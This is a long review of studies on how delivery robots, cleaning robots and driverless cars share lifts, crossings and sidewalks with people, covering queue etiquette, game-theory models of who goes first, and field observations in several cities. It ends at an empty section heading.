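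Babel and colleagues conclude that people accepted the polite robot more but did not comply with it more often. They compared the request with the command separately in each row, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. But all three favour the polite request, and politeness probably increased compliance. Averaged over the rows, about 71% complied with the request and 57% with the command. With groups of this size, such a gap would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

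They put more weight on the 83%, and suggest that society may need to stop thinking of service robots as inferior. The evidence for this is weak. The 83% was not reliably higher than the 68% or the 65%. Participants who had read that the robot was dominant also put the chance of its going first at an average of 75%, against 30% among the others, so some of them may have given up a lift they expected to lose anyway.

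Participants who saw the robot go in against their wishes rated it much lower, and were angrier, than those who had agreed to let it go. This was true even when the robot had asked politely, so asking and then ignoring the answer is apparently not much better than giving a command.

Babel and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if a human courier behaved the same way. In three of the groups, significantly more participants would make way for the courier than for the robot (86% against 68%, 72% against 50%, and 76% against 56%). They were about as willing to make way for a courier who said nothing as for one who asked. The comparison is rough because participants watched the robot but only imagined the human, and they may have pictured someone they would like to help.

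The comparison with the courier is the most informative result on whose place a robot takes. The robot and the courier carry the same meal to the same customer. If the robot just took over the customer's claim, people should make way for both equally often, but they favoured the courier by about 20 percentage points. They may make way partly for the courier's own sake, as someone with a shift to finish. When the 335 participants were asked what the robot was to them, 41% chose "machine", 30% "assistant", 16% "tool" and 12% "servant", while two people chose "colleague".

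The usual exception for need seems to apply less strongly to robots. Babel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less willing to help a robot even when its task was considered more urgent than theirs.

### A robot that waits, yields or cuts in

Most of a robot's trips involve no emergency, so how people react to its ordinary behaviour in line matters more. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line*, using a 69-centimetre-tall delivery robot of a model already in commercial use in South Korea. A researcher steered the robot by hand, which can make it behave identically every time. Thirty people took part, both as bystanders at a lift and as customers in an office.

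As bystanders, participants met the robot at a lift that could take only one of them at a time. The robot either arrived first but let the participant board first (*yielding*), arrived second but boarded first (*cutting in*), or arrived second and boarded second (*first-in-first-out*). Participants rated the robot's acceptability from 1 to 7, and the averages were 4.10 for cutting in, 5.20 for yielding and 5.31 for first-in-first-out. Cutting in was rated significantly worse than the other two, which did not differ reliably. Ratings of how sociable the robot seemed followed the same pattern.

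Kim and colleagues infer that bystanders want a robot to respect the order of the line but do not require it to yield. Their design cannot quite show this, because the participant boarded first in both conditions that people liked. The robot never arrived first and then took its turn. Bystanders may accept first-in-first-out only when it puts them ahead of the robot.

The same people also took the role of customers, ordering something through an app and watching a 35-second video filmed from the robot's position at the lift. Their acceptance ratings were 5.69 when the robot cut in, 5.59 when it yielded and 5.79 when it kept to the order of arrival, with no significant differences. Only as bystanders did they rate cutting in as less acceptable, although Kim and colleagues write that customers did too. People who disliked a robot jumping the queue at the lift seem to have minded it much less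 when it was bringing them something.

The video also lasted equally long in all three cases, so the customers never had to wait longer because the robot gave way. In a busy building, a robot that always gives way could delay them a lot. If a lift takes one passenger at a time and a newcomer turns up for four lifts out of five, a robot that keeps its place boards the next lift, while one that lets every newcomer go first has to wait for the fifth on average. If a newcomer turns up for 19 lifts out of 20, it waits for the twentieth on average.

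### Whose place does the robot have?

People accept some of the demands a robot makes in a queue. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (2024), researchers in Japan put a robot modelled on a human security guard in charge of the line at a children's amusement event for ten days. Visitors generally complied with its directions and reprimands. The robot enforced an order that applied to everyone and did not need a place in the line itself, whereas a delivery robot at a lift competes for space with the people it is talking to.

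The rule against cutting in binds a delivery robot in the sense that people hold the robot to it. In the study by Babel and colleagues, the participant had reached the lift first and, by the ordinary rules of a queue, owed the newcomer nothing, so holding a robot to the rule does not by itself mean that people regard robots as inferior. However, people were more willing to make an exception for a human courier, which shows that they give robots a lower status.

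A robot can therefore get some priority from its customer, but less than a human courier gets for the same delivery, and it usually has to ask. It is still unclear whether a robot is also entitled to a place of its own. When the robot in Seoul gave up a place it had reached first, participants rated it no better than when it had arrived second, which may mean that they had not expected it to give up the place. An experiment in which the robot arrives first and boards first would test this directly, ideally with a human courier doing the same for comparison.

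Until then, a robot maker has good reason to have the machine wait its turn, ask politely when a delivery really is urgent, and accept a refusal. Some people should go ahead of the robot even if it arrived first. Babel and colleagues mention older people who need the lift and anyone who cannot stand for long. A human courier would probably notice such a person and step back, but a robot needs a way to recognise them or a rule that lets anyone who asks go ahead.

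## How do drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first?

When a driver's and a pedestrian's paths cross, the law usually determines who goes first. But each has only a few seconds to judge whether the other will obey it, and a wrong guess can kill the pedestrian, so they also rely on each other's movements and on local custom. Some researchers expect driverless cars to disrupt how this works, because a pedestrian who knows that a car will always stop has no reason to wait for it.

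### Law and custom

In most of the United States, drivers must yield to pedestrians on a marked crossing without traffic lights. At a four-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, whoever stops first goes first. If two drivers stop at the same time, the one on the left gives way. This tie-breaking rule doesn't settle the order when four cars arrive at once, because every driver has another on the right. Someone then has to wave another driver through, or creep forward until the others hold back.

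Some customs contradict the law. In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green, oncoming drivers often let the first driver waiting to turn left go ahead of them, sometimes with a wave or a flash of the headlights. Pennsylvania law requires the turning driver to yield, so this "Pittsburgh left" is illegal. It spread in a hilly area full of two-lane roads, where one car waiting to turn can hold up everybody behind it. A visitor who sets off promptly on green has the right of way but may hit a driver who expected to turn first.

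Drivers often fail to yield when the law requires it. Nichole Morris's team at the University of Minnesota found that only 32% of drivers around St. Paul stopped for pedestrians at crosswalks (Brasuell, *Forget Stop Signs*, 2018). The team then more than doubled this rate with measures meant to change how drivers behave as a group. The law presumably didn't change during that time, so the low initial rate looks like a local habit.

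Cyclists are not a good model for machines to copy either. In drone footage of a German zebra crossing, 59% of cyclists yielded, according to *Assessment of cyclists yielding to pedestrians at an unsignalized zebra crossing*. Three quarters of those who didn't yield rode on although a pedestrian was already on the crossing. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* notes that some drivers speed up to discourage people from stepping out. Black pedestrians also wait about 30% longer than white pedestrians, according to research cited in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026).

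### Which gaps pedestrians accept

If no driver yields, a pedestrian has to decide whether a gap between two vehicles is long enough to cross. Traffic researchers call this decision *gap acceptance*, and the shortest gap, in seconds, that a person would attempt is that person's *critical gap*.

Walking speed sets a rough minimum for the gap in traffic a pedestrian needs. At 1.3 metres per second, a pedestrian takes 2.7 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide and 5.4 seconds to cross two. A car 30 metres away at 20 miles (32 kilometres) per hour arrives in 3.3 seconds, a gap that AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues describe in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) as too short for pedestrians to accept. A pedestrian would clear the near lane in that time but not the far one. Some people use a *rolling gap* instead, setting off before the far lane is clear because they expect the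 car in it to have passed by the time they get there.

The critical gap varies from person to person and moment to moment. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists many influences, including age, luggage, group size, the purpose of the trip, how long the person has waited, the speed and size of the vehicle, and the weather. A driver can see some of these, such as luggage, but not others, such as the purpose of the trip.

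### Eye contact and the car's motion

Many people believe that they settle who goes first by looking at the driver. Of the people AlAdawy and colleagues asked, 66% said they try to make eye contact at a crosswalk without lights, and 79% thought pedestrians can see through a windshield well enough to do so.

The researchers then showed 360 online participants photographs of a car, taken in nine kinds of light and from 5 to 30 metres away. Half of the participants had to say whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and the other half had to say where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91% of the answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres 60% were. When participants did give an answer about the gaze, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the test, the share of participants who thought that pedestrians can see into a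 car had dropped to 53%.

A photograph on a screen shows less than a pedestrian sees on the street, so the true distances at which pedestrians can see a driver's gaze may be somewhat longer. Eye contact would still be of little use with a moving car, because at 25 miles (40 kilometres) per hour a car covers the last 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, and pedestrians must have decided whether to cross by then. Eye contact can help more when the driver has nearly stopped. *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022) found that people who watched videos of an approaching car felt safe to cross more of the time when its driver looked at them.

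Pedestrians mostly judge what a driver intends from the car's motion. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, Lee, Madigan and Giles (2021) observed encounters at several sites and found that honking, flashed headlights and hand gestures were rare at all of them. Pedestrians who answered a questionnaire after crossing also said they relied more on what the vehicle did than on signals from the driver. AlAdawy and colleagues cite an experiment in which most pedestrians managed to cross in front of a car that seemed empty because its driver was hidden.

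A driver who brakes early also signals to the pedestrian that the car is stopping. A car going 50 kilometres per hour needs about 48 metres to stop if the driver brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and about 16 metres at 6 metres per second squared. To stop at the same point, the gentle driver has to start braking about 32 metres sooner, so the pedestrian can see more than two seconds earlier that the car is slowing.

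Looking at the driver can still help, because drivers see pedestrians much better than pedestrians see them. Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) observed 2,560 drivers at four crosswalks. When the pedestrian stared at the approaching driver, 67.7% stopped, compared with 55.1% when the pedestrian did not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance with that many drivers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* reports the researchers' suggestion that drivers may take the stare as a wordless order to stop. So pedestrians are right that their gaze matters, but mainly because it influences the driver, since they seldom learn much from the driver's eyes.

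### The crossing as a game of chicken

Game theorists compare these encounters to *chicken*, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose a pedestrian and a driver reach a crossing at the same moment, and each either goes or waits. Anyone who waits loses 1 point, and anyone who goes while the other waits loses nothing. If both go, they crash and each loses C points, where C is much larger than 1. The table gives the pedestrian's loss first.

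| | Driver waits | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 1 | C, C |

The game has two obvious stable outcomes. Either the driver goes and the pedestrian waits, or the pedestrian goes and the driver waits. Both are stable because neither person can do better by changing only their own choice.

There is also a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses at random. If the driver goes with probability q, a pedestrian loses qC on average by going and 1 by waiting, so the pedestrian is indifferent when q = 1/C. By the same reasoning, the driver is indifferent when the pedestrian goes with probability 1/C. With C = 100, each goes 1% of the time. They crash in one encounter out of 10,000, only one of them goes in about 2%, and both wait in about 98%.

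This is a bad way to run a crossing, because each side loses 1 on average, for a total of 2. If the law, a custom or a driver braking early settles who goes first, one side loses 1 and the other loses nothing. Even an arbitrary rule halves the total loss, as long as each side expects the other to follow it.

The mixed equilibrium also describes streets poorly, because a crash is far worse for the pedestrian than for the driver. If the payoff from a crash is −1,000 for the pedestrian and −100 for the driver, the driver has to go one time in 1,000 to keep the pedestrian indifferent between going and waiting, while the pedestrian goes one time in 100. The pedestrian would then push ahead ten times as often as the driver. In St. Paul, drivers mostly went first even where the law gave pedestrians priority, so people there had apparently settled into the stable outcome in which the pedestrian waits.

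Moving first can change who wins. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models the crossing as an *entry game*, in which the pedestrian steps out or stays on the sidewalk and the car then brakes or keeps going. We can solve such a game backwards, starting with the driver's choice. With the values above, a driver who sees someone step out will brake if there is still room to stop, because 1 is less than C. A pedestrian who expects the driver to brake will therefore step out.

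By this reasoning, pedestrians should already go first when a human driver is sober, attentive and far enough away. They stay on the kerb because they can't be sure the driver is all three.

### What if the car always stops?

If the driver is replaced by a machine that is known never to hit anyone, the probability q is zero. The pedestrian's expected loss from going is then zero, however terrible a crash would be, while the loss from waiting is still 1. The pedestrian's best reply is therefore always to go.

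In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball (2016) concludes from a game of this kind that cautious cars could let pedestrians dominate city streets. He argues that pedestrians now nearly always give way, even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so as long as it has room to brake, people could cross wherever they liked and cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane.

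The more people want to cross, the more this would slow the cars. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and never wait, and a car needs a five-second gap between them to pass. If one pedestrian arrives every five seconds on average, the car's average wait is 3.6 seconds. If one arrives every second, it is almost two and a half minutes. Millard-Ball therefore expects this problem in dense city centres, where he thinks driverless cars would be so slow that some people would walk or cycle instead. Planners could respond by removing crosswalks, fencing in the sidewalks and punishing jaywalkers, or they could redesign the streets for pedestrians and move drop-offs to the edge of the district.

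He also expects driverless cars to exploit one another. A car could cut in front of another, or creep along the kerb at minimum speed until its owner comes out of a stadium, because the cars behind it would brake.

Roboticists use the term *freezing robot* for a machine that keeps yielding until it makes little or no progress. In 2018, Charles Fox and colleagues proposed a model called *Sequential Chicken* as a remedy. It divides the paths of a car and a pedestrian into squares, and time into turns. In every turn, both choose at the same time to advance by one square (slow) or two (fast). The model measures every outcome in seconds lost, and counts a crash as the delay that someone would accept to avoid it. Each pair of positions is a small game of chicken, and its four outcomes are the possible next pairs of positions. A computer can therefore solve the whole game by working backwards from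 the point where the paths cross.

In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but is never certain to. When only one slows, the other goes first. A car following this strategy has a very small chance of not yielding, which gives pedestrians a reason to sometimes let it through. But deliberately accepting even a tiny risk of hitting someone would be hard to defend. One suggestion in later versions is a milder penalty, such as the car coming uncomfortably close.

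*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) was the first study to test this with a real driverless vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar factor. A passenger could cut the power at any time. When the two would otherwise have collided, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time.

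Between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point, the participants' yielding closely matched the model's predictions. Within 1 metre, almost everyone yielded, although the model predicted yielding only about half the time. The vehicle's software treated a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay, whereas the participants' behaviour fitted a delay of only 3 seconds. That is too low a value for being run over, so people were probably reacting to the discomfort of a near miss with a slow vehicle that somebody else could stop.

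On three occasions the passenger had to stop the vehicle. The participants involved said they had deliberately tested the passenger and would not have been so aggressive without this safeguard. They pushed ahead because they trusted somebody to stop the vehicle, much as Millard-Ball predicts for the street.

### Do people exploit cautious cars?

Millard-Ball's argument depends on how sure people are that the car will stop. If a crash counts as a loss of 100, a pedestrian should wait when the chance that the car keeps going is more than 1%. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, give an example in which crossing gains the pedestrian 1, waiting loses 1 and a crash loses 1,000. Crossing is then the better choice only if the car yields more than 99.8% of the time.

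Few people could be that certain about any car. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that a newspaper columnist recorded more than a dozen robotaxis that failed to stop for him in one week. But the calculation assumes that a pedestrian who steps out can't step back. A real pedestrian can take a step while the car is still far away, watch whether it slows, and step back if it doesn't, so testing a car is much less risky than it is in the game.

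According to The Drive, Millard-Ball himself pointed out that people may not be able to tell which cars are automated and may wait to be safe. This objection is weaker now, at least for robotaxis with conspicuous sensors.

Şahin and colleagues tested what pedestrians do when they are sure a car will yield. Thirty-six participants delivered pizza in a virtual city and could either cross through a gap in traffic or wait for a much larger one. The researchers told them that driverless cars would always yield and that human drivers might not. Participants could also signal to a human driver to stop, which worked half the time.

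Participants crossed in front of driverless cars in 71% of the trials and in front of human drivers in 57%. About half of the crossings in front of human drivers came after a driver had agreed to stop. Şahin and colleagues report 73% against 26%, but the lower figure apparently leaves out those agreed crossings. When the researchers kept only the human-driven trials in which participants had negotiated with the driver, the difference disappeared (71% against 72%). The comparison is a little unfair because people who ask a driver to stop probably want to cross more than others do. Still, it suggests that participants were responding to the risk and had no particular wish to bully a machine.

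The same experiment tested whether social norms would restrain pedestrians. Participants had a 38% chance of crossing when alone, averaged over both kinds of car. A police officer nearby reduced this to 16%, although jaywalking was legal in the virtual city. A mother with a child made no difference (39%), and another pedestrian who started crossing raised it to 74%. These results only partly support the view that manners will protect cautious cars. People conform to what others do, so once a few pedestrians walk out in front of robotaxis, others may follow.

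Evidence from real streets on whether pedestrians are more cautious around self-driving cars is mixed. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed close encounters recorded in six American cities. Pedestrians moved at an average of 1.08 metres per second near a self-driving test car with visible sensors, and 1.28 near other cars. The slower walking suggests caution, but the test car may have approached people differently. In simulations, pedestrians modelled on the recordings yielded in 46% of encounters with the test car and 37% with other cars. In San Francisco in June 2023, a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) noticed pedestrians and drivers keeping their distance from a Waymo, as if they were unsure what it would do.

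Drivers' behaviour provides better evidence that people exploit autonomous cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases in which a driver changed lanes in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of a human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymos and 9.57 metres for human-driven cars, and a similar difference remained between cars at similar speeds. However, drivers left less than 5 metres in only 9.1% of the Waymo cases, compared with 14.4% of the human-driven ones. If drivers felt free to bully Waymos, they should have made these very tight cut-ins more often.

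Alhuraish and colleagues mention other explanations. Drivers may have noticed that the Waymo brakes reliably, which makes a smaller gap less dangerous. The Waymo also leaves more space behind the car ahead, which may give other drivers room to merge that they would not find elsewhere.

Earlier field tests reached different conclusions about who takes advantage of automated cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch experiment that concluded drivers could exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them. In another experiment, only people who trusted the technology followed an automated car more closely. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator drove differently depending on whether the automated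 car yielded, refused to yield or responded to what they did. So people adapt to an automated car's behavior, at least once they have seen it.

Few people in the street recordings can have had much experience with driverless cars. Waymo's dataset dates from 2021 and the one that Pu and colleagues used from 2023, years before the company's service reached its present size. The participants in the virtual city, who exploited driverless cars most freely, had been told in advance that the cars would stop. To find out whether pedestrians learn this from experience, researchers could film the same crossings in San Francisco year after year and count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human drivers at the same distance and speed.

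## What happens when robots share sidewalks and halls with people?

Delivery and cleaning robots move at roughly walking pace, so a bad encounter with one usually delays a pedestrian by a few seconds. Researchers have followed commercial robots through streets, a campus and an airport to see how people deal with them. Several conclude that the robots get through mainly because people make room for them, and their videos contain many examples. But the one study that counted encounters on a large scale suggests that robots give way about as often as people do, though in a different way.

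### Making room on the street

Between August 2022 and March 2023, two researchers spent three days following Starship's delivery robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) reports that they recorded about 12 hours of video. A later paper on the same fieldwork gives about six hours, presumably because two cameras filmed at the same time. A third researcher spent a week in Tallinn, Estonia, to check the observations against robots there. The robots are knee-high, have six wheels and weigh about 35 kilograms. The researchers placed some orders themselves so they could follow a robot from the shop to the customer.

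People on the street paid the robots little visible attention, but many changed how they walked. Two pedestrians walking side by side on a narrow sidewalk saw a robot coming, moved into single file and squeezed past a post along the kerb. Another, caught between a robot and a lamp post, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker taking a delivery pulled a trolley closer and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone.

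A window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside for an approaching robot. A person would probably have hurried through the gap, but the robot seemed to slow down. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and then kicked it lightly. Someone who saw only the kick might have recorded it as an attack.

Pelikan and colleagues use the term *accommodation work* for the small adjustments that bystanders make so that a machine can get through. They point out that people who accommodate a robot haven't necessarily accepted it.

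Sometimes people can't adjust in time. One pedestrian was matching the changing speed of a robot ahead when it braked so hard that its back wheels left the ground, though nothing was visibly in its way. The pedestrian stopped just short of it with one arm out for balance, then stepped left to overtake, but the robot started moving again. The stop was not accountable in Garfinkel's sense, because nobody on the street could see the reason for it.

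In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) reexamined the same recordings to ask whether people and robots on a sidewalk collaborate, as roboticists often say they do. In one case, a robot drove straight at three people walking together on a wide sidewalk, then braked, and the group curved around it. Among people, a lone walker is expected to go around a group. In another case, someone pushing a stroller moved up against the shop fronts to let a robot pass, but still had to stop completely and blew out their cheeks in exasperation. British pedestrians would normally let the stroller go first where space is tight.

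In a third case, at the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked because a pedestrian had crossed in front of it. A second pedestrian, who had been waiting, took the stop as an invitation to go, then hurried out of the way when the robot set off towards them. Reeves and colleagues conclude that "accommodation" describes such encounters better than "collaboration", since the people tried to work out what the robot was doing and it showed no sign of doing the same for them.

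The researchers selected these cases because they show the adjustments clearly, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often a robot forces somebody to stop. The researchers also don't know how many of the people had encountered the robots before. Starship had been operating in Milton Keynes since 2018, so walking in single file may already have been a habit for many residents.

### Cleaning robots at an airport

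Brown and colleagues filmed two models of cleaning robot, one chest-high and one hip-high, for six hours at a major European airport. They picked out 40 noteworthy moments and transcribed 22 of them in detail. Like the British recordings, these selected moments show what can go wrong, and sometimes what goes smoothly, but not how often either happens.

One robot was sweeping in front of a closed gate, where it disturbed nobody. This was a sensible place to clean until a plane arrived and its passengers poured out. Within a few minutes, the robot was stuck behind a luggage trolley in the middle of the crowd, and a cleaning supervisor had to drive it away.

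In a hall, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of the way before they reached it. All four people stopped too. After a few seconds they began to walk around the robot, just as it started moving towards the mother and child. The mother pulled the child along to get past in time. Brown and colleagues call this the *halting problem* (unrelated to the one in computer science), meaning that people can't tell whether a stopped machine is yielding or stuck. Driverless cars have the same problem in traffic.

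A robot was heading for the gap between the first and second person in a café queue. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back to make way, but the robot stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person made even more room. The robot then turned and went around the queue instead, so the third person had to move as well.

Travellers waited outside the toilets for their companions, with luggage at their feet. A robot went back and forth about a metre from the doors and drove between a couple and their bags, which they had to snatch out of its path. Then it stopped in front of a toilet door. A machine that treats a traveller and a suitcase as two separate obstacles registers the floor between them as free. People see that the traveller and suitcase belong together, just as they see that two friends are walking together.

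### How close do the encounters get?

Measuring how common trouble is requires filming a fixed place and counting incidents. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues did this for *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022) at Northern Arizona University, where Starship had launched a fleet of 30 robots in 2019. They mounted cameras at ten busy spots on campus for five days in autumn 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video.

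They measured *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one user leaving a spot and the next reaching it. If a robot leaves a spot and a student reaches it 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Crashes are too rare to study directly, so traffic engineers use this measure to count near misses, which happen more often.

Gehrke and colleagues counted only intervals of five seconds or less and left out cases in which people had approached a robot on purpose. This gave 201 encounters with an average of 2.79 seconds. Nine involved other users, such as e-scooter riders. The rest break down as follows:

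| Post-encroachment time | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 seconds ("dangerous") | 38 | 2 |
| Over 1.5 and up to 3 seconds ("moderate") | 54 | 12 |
| Over 3 and up to 5 seconds ("normal") | 77 | 9 |

Twelve of the pedestrian cases had a value of zero. According to Gehrke and colleagues, this means either that the person and the robot collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot, as might happen when someone steps over it. *Got robot delivery?*, a Northern Arizona University news article about the study, describes all 12 as collisions, which is a stronger claim than the researchers made.

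These numbers look small next to the traffic. If the video was spread evenly over the ten sites, the average counts imply that robots passed the cameras about 3,000 times and pedestrians about 76,000 times. On that estimate, robots came within five seconds of somebody on about one pass in 15 and had a "dangerous" encounter on about one in 75. Pedestrians had a dangerous encounter on about one pass in 2,000.

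The word "dangerous" also needs care because the threshold of 1.5 seconds comes from research on cyclists and turning cars, and the researchers call their thresholds "somewhat subjective and arbitrary". A robot travelling at four miles (6.4 kilometres) per hour covers 2.7 metres in 1.5 seconds. People who follow one another at arm's length through a station step on the same spot less than a second apart, and nobody regards this as a near miss. The study has no figures for pedestrians passing each other, so it can't show whether robots come closer than people do.

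Nearly a third of the close encounters between robots and pedestrians happened at a single site where three other paths joined the main one. Encounters tended to be closer when the robot was first to reach the point where their paths crossed, and less close when the two met head-on, probably because people could see the robot coming. In half of the dangerous cases where the robot got there first, the pedestrian did nothing to avoid it. Some may not have noticed it, while others may have judged correctly that it would miss them.

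### Do people carry the burden?

The campus study also recorded who tried to avoid whom. Two thirds of the pedestrians (113 of 169) changed course or speed, as did 9 of the 23 cyclists. Gehrke and colleagues do not list the robots' actions separately, but they give totals for everybody involved, and subtracting the people's actions leaves a rough estimate:

| | Pedestrians and cyclists (192) | Robots (201, estimated) |
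|---|---|---|
| Swerved | 114 | fewer than 20 |
| Stopped or slowed | 6 | about 100 |
| Did nothing | 70 | about 80 |

Two pedestrians sped up. The researchers also write that in the closer encounters where the robot came first, it was more likely to swerve than to do nothing, but this is hard to reconcile with their totals.

By this estimate, robots reacted in about 60% of the encounters, nearly as often as people. The two sides therefore share the burden fairly evenly, if "burden" means how often each reacts. But the robots reacted by stopping, while the people went around. A robot that stops loses some time, and the pedestrian still has to find a way past it. The videos from England and the airport show the same pattern.

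A smaller study found a similar share among pedestrians. For *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) watched 25 encounters with Serve Robotics' machines in West Hollywood, California. Eleven people veered, five slowed down or stopped, and nine did neither. So 64% adjusted, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Marohn also describes 64% of the reactions as neutral, which doesn't fit the other figures.

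People also change course for each other, as the corridor experiment in Bordeaux showed, so even a reliable figure of two thirds wouldn't prove that the robots are a burden. A fair test would compare how much pedestrians adjust for a robot with how much they adjust for a person moving at a similar speed in the same place, and neither study did this.

Cheon and Shin (2026) make the strongest version of the claim in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, where they use the term *robot privilege* for a tacit expectation that people will yield to robots and not the other way around. They spent over 120 hours in two districts of Seoul, walking beside delivery robots that had been operating there for more than a year. They also interviewed robot operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses, and had more than 30 shorter conversations with couriers, cleaners, residents and others.

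The robots in Seoul mostly held their course while people stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction. If somebody was in the way, the robots honked or played a polite recording that said, "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass." They used these sounds almost exclusively on people and drove silently around dogs, signs, boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor who was looking at a phone, but drove quietly around a barking dog.

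This is better evidence of privilege than a pedestrian stepping aside, because it shows that the robots could go around and that their software treated people differently. One innocent explanation is that people, unlike signs, understand requests, and a human courier with a heavy box would also say "excuse me". But a courier would usually shift a little as well. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2025), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the robots rarely made the first move to avoid anyone. Neither paper counts such encounters, so "rarely" rests on the researchers' impression from two weeks of walking.

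The privilege also covers only the right of way. People in Seoul freely touched the robots and fiddled with their antennas, and some casually opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants, which they would hardly do to a courier's bag.

How much people had to adjust depended on the place. In the central business district, hurrying office workers often didn't notice the knee-high robots until the last moment, which led to abrupt stops and near-collisions. In the quieter district, people had time to watch the robots, and some blocked them for fun. Street workers had learned what to expect from the robots. A cargo driver told Cheon and Shin that two robots came by together at lunchtime and added, "That's when I move my cart aside for a moment." A leaflet distributor said, "That thing only goes straight. People go around."

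Paid staff also helped the robots. Operators in ordinary clothes followed them at a distance, corrected their routes and speed, and stayed out of sight when customers collected their orders. Shop workers had to carry food outside and load it, which a human courier would have done for them. The robots seemed to passers-by to run smoothly partly because of this work, and would presumably have caused more trouble without it.

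### Help and harassment

People also do things for robots voluntarily. In the second half of 2021, Pittsburgh ran a pilot with small delivery robots from Kiwibot. Each weighed about 15 kilograms and showed eye-like shapes on a screen. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed the robots for 25 hours over 16 sessions and interviewed eight pedestrians. Customers placed only nine orders, so the company sent the robots on another 1,400 simulated deliveries to see how the public would react.

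When one robot got a wheel stuck at the edge of the sidewalk, a woman studied it for a minute, spoke to it softly, lifted it out and patted it. A construction worker picked up a hose lying across the sidewalk so another robot could drive under it. Near the end of the pilot, stuck robots began to sound a siren and display "HELP ME". A woman on the phone freed one with her foot, then photographed it when the screen changed to "THANK YOU".

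These people seemed to enjoy helping, so it is odd to call their help a burden. But Weinberg and colleagues cite a study from Estonia, where passers-by freed robots from snow and some people on social media complained that the public was working for delivery companies for free. Still, anyone can walk past a stuck robot. One man in Pittsburgh photographed his dog next to one. The person with the stroller in England didn't have that choice, because the robot was coming towards them and there was nowhere else to go.

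The observers in Pittsburgh saw no collisions or near-collisions, which they attribute to the quiet routes and to the robots stopping and waiting when somebody came too close. However, the log for the whole pilot contains 17 incidents involving outsiders, mostly attacks on the robots. Seven people kicked a robot, three flipped one over or threw one into a dumpster, and others vandalised them. One robot collided with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer.

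A robot can also cause trouble without touching anyone. One woman's two dogs were barking at a robot, so she stepped into the street to get them away from it, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. A mother and four children stopped to inspect another robot and blocked the sidewalk for over a minute. Such scenes may become rarer as the novelty wears off, though dogs may take longer than people to get used to the robots.

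### How good is good enough?

Brown and colleagues discuss whether their airport robots were already good enough, and give both sides. In the robots' favor, they mostly avoided collisions, and the delays were short. Passengers are used to getting around obstacles, so the airport kept working. The cleaning staff also found that the robots saved them time.

Their first objection is that small frustrations add up. They do, but the total depends heavily on how many robots there are. If a robot delays 100 people by three seconds each in a day, they lose five minutes altogether, which is a small loss. Pedestrians would notice the delays more if they had to go around a robot on every block. At the busiest of the ten campus sites in Arizona, a robot already passed about every two minutes on average. Brown and colleagues also mention reports of delivery robots causing traffic jams in American cities.

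The second objection is that "good enough" relied on the cleaners, who had to supervise the robots, rescue them and sometimes mop the same floor again. Much of the etiquette also came from the cleaners, who took over when a robot got too close to people. A robot needs much less social skill if somebody else chooses the right time to send it out. The cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were emptier, and some shop owners in Seoul refused robot orders at lunchtime.

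Operators should probably judge a robot together with its timetable and its staff, because a machine that blocks a crowd of arriving passengers may cause no trouble at three in the morning. Scheduling doesn't solve everything, though, since a food delivery robot has to go out when people want to eat.

### People who cannot step aside

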